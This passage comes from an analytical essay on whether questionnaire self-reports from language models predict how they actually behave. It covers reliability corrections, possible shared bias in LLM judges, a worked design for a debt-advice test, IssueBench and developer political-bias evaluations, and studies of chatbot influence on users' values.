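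The average correlation with human ratings was 0.09 for self-reports (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18) and 0.51 for judge ratings (0.28 to 0.66). If the human ratings were mostly noise, they would be very unlikely to correlate this strongly with the judges' ratings. The human ratings therefore reflected real differences between the models, most of which did not show up in the self-reports.

### Verbosity and guardedness

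Contreras estimated the reliability of the human ratings by comparing two halves of each model's ratings. The table shows how far noise could have lowered each correlation between self-report and human ratings. The "ceiling" is the correlation we would observe if the true correlation were 1.

| Factor | Observed correlation | Reliability of human ratings | Ceiling | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
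| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | 0.55 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The case for weak measurement as an explanation is strongest for verbosity. The ratings have a reliability of 0.31 and the self-reports 0.994, which puts the ceiling on the observed correlation at 0.56. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.40 by that ceiling gives about 0.71, so noisy ratings may be hiding a strong link between the models' self-reports and how verbose they are.

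But 0.71 is a very uncertain estimate. The confidence interval around the observed 0.40 includes zero, and the correction makes the interval wider. When Contreras left out one developer's models at a time, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.47. GPT-5.4 Nano probably contributes a lot to the correlation, because it described itself as the least verbose model, 3.7 standard deviations below average, and people also rated it the least verbose.

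Word counts are free of rater noise, but self-reported verbosity correlated with them at only 0.12. The verbosity factor covers more than length, though, and the self-reports correlated at 0.35 with the number of offers of further help. Among replies to the same prompt, higher self-reported verbosity went with higher human ratings for 13 of the 20 prompts. Some link is therefore likely, but its strength is unclear.

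For guardedness, correcting for measurement error widens the gap, which counts against weak measurement as the explanation. Guardedness ratings were the most reliable of the five factors, and human and judge ratings agreed best on this factor, at 0.63. A true correlation of 0.7 should have appeared as about 0.54, but the observed correlation was −0.14, or −0.18 after correction. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it among the most guarded models.

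The failure to predict guardedness is therefore more informative than a failure to predict verbosity would have been. The verbosity ratings were so noisy that even a fairly strong link could easily have produced a low correlation in 25 models. The guardedness ratings were good enough that a strong link should have been visible, though the confidence interval is wide, so a weak positive link remains possible.

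The models also differed in guardedness, with self-report scores from 2.77 to 4.67, so a lack of variation can't explain the result. Limited variation may well matter for deference, where every model scored between 1.01 and 1.98. The human ratings of deference were also unreliable, so the correlation of −0.10 is weak evidence either way.

The choice of prompts offers a better defense of surveys. Most of the 20 prompts, such as one about how many litter boxes two cats need, give a model little reason to be cautious. On the four prompts written for guardedness, the correlation was 0.35, and it was positive for each prompt. That result rests on a median of seven ratings per model and was not significant after Contreras corrected for the number of tests. But it is a specific reason to repeat the study with many more prompts that call for caution.

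### When LLM judges agree with self-reports

Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings, even though the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.59 with each other. A shared bias, such as a common idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, may affect both the self-reports and the judges' ratings.

Contreras tested this by asking whether a single trait could produce all three correlations. Suppose it influences self-reports, judges' ratings and people's ratings with strengths a, b and c, each between 0 and 1. The correlations would then be

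self-report and judges = ab
judges and people = bc
self-report and people = ac

Multiplying the top two gives ab²c, which can't be larger than ac. The correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed 0.18 is lower, but with only 25 models the confidence interval for the shortfall includes zero. A direct comparison of 0.53 with 0.18 gave a p-value of 0.042, which would not be significant after correcting for tests of five factors.

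Some of the difference could also come from noise, because people rated far fewer replies than the judges did. Correcting for the reliability of the human ratings raises the correlation from 0.18 to 0.26, which is still about half of 0.53. Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the difference either. After Contreras controlled for them, the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings rose to 0.67. A shared bias is therefore plausible, but the study doesn't establish it.

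If the bias is real, a study validated only by LLM judges could report that models describe their responsiveness fairly well, even though people reading the same replies would largely disagree. As with survey formats, adding more judges wouldn't average out a bias they all share. Showing that judges broadly agree with people isn't enough either, because the judges in this study did so and may still have been biased.

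The risk is greatest when a judge has to rate something loosely defined, such as how well a reply suits the user. It is smaller in the Google study of advice, where the judge only had to identify which of two actions a reply recommended. A shared bias also poorly explains the weak matches that Rakshit and colleagues found between stated values and advice, because it would probably make a model's replies look closer to its stated values than they are.

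### Errors that the correction can't remove

The formula for attenuation accounts only for random noise. A habit of agreeing with statements is a systematic error, and Contreras's questionnaire doesn't separate it from the traits. He reversed the wording of about half the statements to control for this habit, but his final scoring key doesn't balance them. Agreeing with any retained statement raises the score for guardedness, boldness or verbosity, or lowers the score for responsiveness or deference. A model that agrees with almost everything would therefore appear guarded, bold and verbose. A better-balanced questionnaire might predict behaviour more accurately.

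The question format may matter even more. The 60 scenarios cover the same 12 tendencies as the statements, but the model picks which of four replies it would be most likely to give. Scores from the two formats correlated at −0.07 on average. The high reliability used in the correction comes from repeating the same statements, so it doesn't show that a model describes itself consistently when the format changes. Contreras accepts that part of the gap may come from the difference between survey prompts and open-ended chat, and not be specific to self-description.

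His results are therefore strong evidence against one version of the defence, that questionnaires would become predictive if they replaced human traits with concepts suited to models. Better questions might still help, since Kocielnik and colleagues found much stronger links when they asked about a specific task, at least within one conversation. The raters also judged each factor by a single sentence, while the questionnaire used 10 to 29 statements about varied habits. For example, only six of the 16 guardedness statements are about refusal or risky requests. Others describe a functional tone or a reluctance to express tastes, which a reader might not count as holding back.

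The evidence also comes from a single-author preprint. Of its 20 prompts, 18 are only one message long, so it shows little about longer conversations. Some of the 25 models are closely related, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

An earlier version of his analysis also scored some statements in the wrong direction. After he corrected this, the average link was still weak, but a positive correlation for guardedness disappeared. Guardedness is now the factor that counts most against the defence. The corrected direction makes sense, because agreeing with "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse" now raises a model's guardedness score.

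## What a direct test of transfer would need to show

Contreras's study comes close to a direct test of transfer, because it compared questionnaire answers with free text that the same models wrote in other conversations. But it covered only 25 models and 20 prompts and wasn't tied to any particular use. A more useful test would start from a decision someone has to make, because the decision determines which behaviour matters and how accurate the survey has to be.

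Suppose a charity runs an online service for people in debt and wants to choose one of six models for its chatbot. Some users could have part of their debts written off through a formal procedure, and the charity worries that a model might press them to repay everything. It wants to know whether a short survey can identify the models most likely to do this.

### Designing the test

After naming the use and the decision, the charity draws 200 real requests at random, with users' permission, from people who were choosing between full repayment and formal debt relief, and removes their names. It uses real requests because ones written by researchers may echo the survey's wording or state the dilemma more neatly than users do. For example, a real user might write three paragraphs about a broken boiler before mentioning the loan.

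Before testing any model, the charity writes down which answers should predict which behaviour. In its survey, models rate ten statements from 1 to 7, such as "People should repay everything they borrow, even if they have to go without." The charity predicts that models with higher average ratings will recommend full repayment in a larger share of conversations. Without a stated prediction, researchers who compared ten statements with five kinds of behaviour would have 50 correlations to choose from. Two or three of these would probably be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance.

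The survey and the advice are in separate sessions, because a questionnaire earlier in the conversation can change what a model does next. Each advice session has several turns, and the charity writes the user's later messages in advance so that every model receives the same ones. In half the sessions the user only repeats that she feels she ought to pay, while in the other half she reveals that she is behind with her rent. Comparing the two halves helps to distinguish yielding to the user from adapting to new facts.

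The models are free to hedge, so by the end of a conversation a model can have recommended repaying in full, recommended seeking relief, explained both without recommending either, or done none of these, for example if it only refers the user to a human adviser. The charity reports how often each outcome occurs.

Experienced debt advisers code a random sample of the conversations without knowing which model wrote them or how it answered the survey. An LLM judge can code the rest if its codes closely match theirs, including on hedged replies. The charity can't rely on the judge alone, because a judge may share biases with the models it rates.

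Finally, the charity checks its predictions on models and requests that played no part in designing the survey. If it drops the statements that predicted badly among the first models it tries, the remaining ones will seem to predict better than they do. A fair check would use newly released models and a different kind of request, such as one for advice on whether to borrow from a relative.

### Two cheap rivals

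A survey can predict advice to some extent and still be of little use, because the charity could make the prediction in other ways, such as by assuming that every model behaves like the average model. Suppose the average model recommends full repayment in 30 per cent of conversations, and the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Predicting 30 per cent for every model would typically be wrong by about 10 points. If survey scores correlate with the true rates at 0.4, using them would reduce the typical error only to about 9.2 points (10 × √(1 − 0.4²)).

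The average gives the same prediction for all six models, so it can't help the charity choose between them. But the charity could also hold a few conversations with each model and count the recommendations. With n conversations, chance adds a variance of about 0.3 × 0.7 / n to a model's rate, which is 0.0525 for four conversations. The real differences between models have a variance of 0.1², or 0.01. The expected correlation between the sampled rate and the true rate is therefore

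√(0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0525)) = 0.4

Four conversations per model would rank the models about as well as the survey. The table shows roughly what the charity could expect from picking the model with the lowest predicted rate, assuming the true rates follow a bell curve.

| Basis for choosing among six models | Correlation with true rate | Expected full-repayment rate of the chosen model |
|---|---|---|
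| Average of all models (so a random choice) | 0 | 30% |
| Survey | 0.40 | 25% |
| 4 conversations with each | 0.40 | 25% |
| 10 conversations with each | 0.57 | 23% |
| 25 conversations with each | 0.74 | 21% |
| Perfect knowledge | 1 | 17% |

A survey is more likely to be useful when behaviour takes a long time to observe. If an adviser needs half an hour to code a conversation, 25 conversations with each of six models take 75 hours. With 100 candidate models, the charity might reasonably use the survey to shortlist models before holding conversations with them. The survey would also be more useful if the behaviour were rare, since a handful of conversations would probably miss it.

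### Why more responses can't replace more models

The charity would first have to find out whether the correlation really is 0.4. The number of models this takes is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3

Here z is the expected correlation r after the same conversion that Kocielnik and colleagues used before averaging. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the correlation is real. For r = 0.4, z is 0.424 and n is about 47, close to Contreras's own estimate of 50. A study of 25 models would have only about a 51 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80 per cent power takes about 85 models.

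Researchers can easily collect more replies from each model, which reduces the noise in its score. But each model still contributes only one point to the correlation. The next table assumes a true correlation of 0.4, a perfectly reliable survey and a reliability of 0.1 for a score based on a single reply.

| Replies per model | Reliability of behaviour score | Expected correlation | Models needed |
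|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 136 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 69 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 48 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.40 | 47 |

Going from 5 to 100 replies helps a great deal, but adding more after that helps little. Even if the charity had perfect scores, a correlation of 0.4 across only 12 models would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.79.

The calculation also treats the models as independent, but closely related models are not. Few developers have trained their own models from scratch, so finding 47 models that differ enough may be the hardest part of the test.

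### Results that would favour each view

The three views make different predictions, but a correlation between one survey and one task can't distinguish them. The charity could distinguish them by adding a general values questionnaire, a multiple-choice version of the debt requests and some requests on another subject. From the general questionnaire, the charity might predict that models with higher conformity scores recommend full repayment more often. All the links in the table are between separate sessions.

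| Link tested | Answers carry over | Answers depend on format | Transfer depends on the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questionnaire and free-text debt advice | Clear | Little or none | Weak |
| Debt statements and free-text debt advice | Clear | Little or none | Clear |
| Debt statements and multiple-choice debt advice | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Debt statements and free-text advice on sharing an inheritance | Some | Little or none | Weak |

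The result in the top row would be the best evidence that models have general dispositions that appear in both surveys and advice. If the link were strong for multiple choice but disappeared in free text, with the requests otherwise unchanged, that would support the view that the format produces the answers. If the debt statements predicted free-text debt advice but not the inheritance advice, and the general questionnaire predicted neither, the best explanation would be that the debt statements closely match the behaviour they predict.

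Some positive results would not show transfer. If the link appears only when the survey and the advice share a conversation, priming is enough to explain it. If the link disappears when the charity paraphrases the survey statements, or holds only for users who write that they want to "repay everything", shared wording is the more likely cause. A survey question that nearly repeats the request might predict the advice very well, but the charity could just as easily send the model the request itself.

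If both measures are reliable and the correlation across 47 models is zero, the confidence interval runs from about -0.29 to 0.29. A strong link would then be very unlikely, though a weak one could still exist.

### Tests built on writing requests

Some researchers skip the survey and measure positions directly in the text that models write. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale for political writing. Much of the same team had earlier shown how models' answers to the Political Compass Test change with its format. For *IssueBench*, they started from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots, and used GPT-4 to find those about political issues and those asking for help with writing.

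They extracted 212 issues and 3,916 templates from these. Annotators made each template by removing the issue and any slant from a real request while keeping its spelling, including errors such as "poeem". Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every template with every version of each issue gives 2.49 million prompts. The researchers tested eight models from late 2024 on a sample of 1,000 templates, with five responses to each prompt.

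An LLM judge sorted the texts into one-sided support, hedged support, neutral, hedged opposition, one-sided opposition and refusal. Two researchers coded 500 responses by hand and disagreed on only 14. The judge's average F1 score on these responses was 0.77, rising to 0.88 when the researchers merged the one-sided and hedged categories for each side. People can agree on what counts as hedging, but the judge was less accurate at identifying it than at identifying which side a text took, and it almost never confused support with opposition.

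On 180 of the 212 neutrally worded issues, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's texts took the same stance. That stance was for or against on 111 issues and neutral on 69. The model often hedged even when the prompt asked for one side. On 77 of the positively worded issues, most of its texts were favourable but mentioned a drawback.

The more often GPT-4o-mini wrote only favourably about an issue by default, the less often it wrote only critically when asked to, with a correlation of −0.65 across issues. This supports sampling behaviour as an alternative to surveys, because responses to one kind of writing request predicted responses to another better than most surveys in earlier sections predicted anything outside the survey.

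The eight models took very similar stances. Röttger and colleagues compared how often each model took each stance, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. Averaged over the issues, it was 0.02 for the least similar pair and below 0.01 for models in the same family. One clear exception was China's political system, which the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 72B wrote about more favourably than the others did. The models varied so little that even an excellent survey could hardly rank them by their political writing, and the average of any seven would predict the eighth very well.

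*IssueBench* would be more useful for testing whether a single model takes the same position in a survey and in its writing, because it covers 212 issues. The researchers did not survey the models, so that test remains to be done. The benchmark also leaves out later turns of a conversation, languages other than English and requests for personal advice. Its issues and templates come from real users, but many of the combinations don't. For example, few people are likely to have asked for a spy film about cryptocurrency regulation.

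### Developers' tests of even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic have also moved away from multiple choice when testing their models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticises tests such as the Political Compass for covering only a narrow part of everyday use. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 then graded the replies from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

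OpenAI reports low bias scores, at most 0.138 among its older models and about 30 per cent lower for GPT-5. Bias was greatest in replies to emotionally charged questions, particularly liberal ones. These results suggest that a model's answer to a neutral question poorly predicts how it will reply to an angry user.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT replies in real use show signs of political bias, but that total includes replies about subjects such as recipes and computer code. If one reply in a thousand concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01 per cent would mean that one political reply in ten showed signs of bias. The test doesn't cover answers that draw on web searches, and its detailed results are for US English.

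Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares replies to paired requests, one from each side of a political dispute. Its 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and include requests for essays, stories, jokes and the model's opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally helpful and well argued, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

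| Model | Even-handed pairs | Replies that acknowledge opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | not stated |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | not stated |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

A model can score highly for even-handedness by writing equally forceful essays for both sides, so each reply may still be one-sided, and a user normally sees only one of them. The score also doesn't show how the model would answer a survey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both scored highly for even-handedness, although they were among the models that leaned left in Törnberg and Schimmel's surveys. These findings are compatible because a model may pick left-leaning survey options and still help conservatives just as well as liberals.

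The scores also partly reflect the instructions each model was given. Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its chat service, which asks for even-handed behaviour, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. So the charity in the invented example would have to test each model with the system prompt it planned to use.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of even-handedness grades, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar test. Greater consistency doesn't make the model graders more accurate. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply only observed that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, while Claude marked such pairs down. A model that often hedges could therefore score higher with GPT-5 as the grader than with Claude.

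Anthropic's test uses single messages, mostly on American topics, and weights all topics equally. In April 2026, the company reported scores of 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95 per cent for Opus 4.7, according to the website AI Productivity. Anthropic introduced a multi-turn test of election integrity for Claude Opus 5, but it concerns harmful requests more than balance.

Staying neutral may be much harder in long conversations. The website Vetto published a neutrality test with conversations of 26 to 30 messages, in which the best model, Grok 4.3, passed 72 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 30 per cent. A language model played the user and four others acted as judges. The pass rates depend on Vetto's own criteria, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's percentages. They are still a reason not to assume that a model that gives one balanced reply will stay balanced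 throughout a long conversation.

Both developers rely mainly on model graders, so their scores don't show whether users find the replies fair. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Prompting many of the models to be more neutral increased users' trust. For a company that cares about trust, users' ratings may be a better measure of behaviour than scores from model graders.

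### Whether the advice changes what people choose

Even a survey that predicted advice perfectly would not measure how that advice affects users. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured one possible effect, a change in which values people consider important. They had 200 US adults write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. After each dilemma, participants filled in part of a Schwartz questionnaire, rating items from 1 to 6.

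For the second dilemma, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing. The models were prompted to help participants think, without recommending an action or promoting any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The main outcome was the average rating of seven items about personal interests minus the average rating of ten items about social interests.

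Compared with the summary, the conversations moved this score towards personal interests by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. By the third dilemma, which participants handled without AI, the differences from the control group were close to zero.

The study is good evidence that a conversation can briefly change which values people report as important, even when the model has instructions not to promote any. It doesn't isolate the cause, because participants who had a conversation also spent about four minutes longer on the task. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models may have passed on a Western emphasis on personal interests, but they didn't measure which values the models' messages expressed.

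The direction of the shift is also a problem for predicting such effects from a survey. Users here moved towards achievement and power. In Song and colleagues' study, models rated themselves high on benevolence and low on power, so one might expect conversations with them to make users more concerned about others. The two studies used different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they show why a survey of a model can't replace a study of its users.

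The results also don't show that participants reached different decisions, since Rahman and colleagues did not score which course of action participants recommended. Participants' advice contained more words and ideas from their own conversation than from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. But how much they took up did not explain how far their values shifted.

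*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring a choice. Its 336 participants used an 8-point scale to rate how much the United States should spend on defence, before and after talking to one of three chatbots. One argued for lower spending, one for higher spending and one stayed neutral.

| Chatbot | Average change in preferred spending | Difference from neutral chatbot |
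|---|---|---|
| For lower spending | −0.44 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| Neutral | −0.25 | |
| For higher spending | +0.18 | +0.43 (p = 0.009) |

Only the chatbot that argued for higher spending had a clear effect compared with the neutral one. Wise and colleagues present the results as evidence that framing an issue in terms of values is enough to influence people. But both partisan chatbots were instructed to "persuasively convince the user", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the framing from the effect of trying to persuade. A chatbot that gives advice without such an instruction might have a smaller effect.

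They also report that people often moved away from a chatbot that opposed their values, but the evidence for this is weak. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favored lower spending, 12 wanted more spending afterward, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one. Among liberals who talked to the chatbot that favored higher spending, the researchers count 32 of 62 as reacting against it. That matches the number whose ratings did not change, and only seven lowered their preferred spending. The analysis also leaves out 178 people who dropped out or did not complete the required steps, some of whom may have left because they disliked the chatbot.

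Neither study tracked people as they made decisions that affected their own lives. The charity could do this by randomly assigning users to one of two models that its advisers considered safe but that recommended full repayment at different rates. Three months later, it could compare how many users in each group had applied for debt relief and how many were still behind with their rent.
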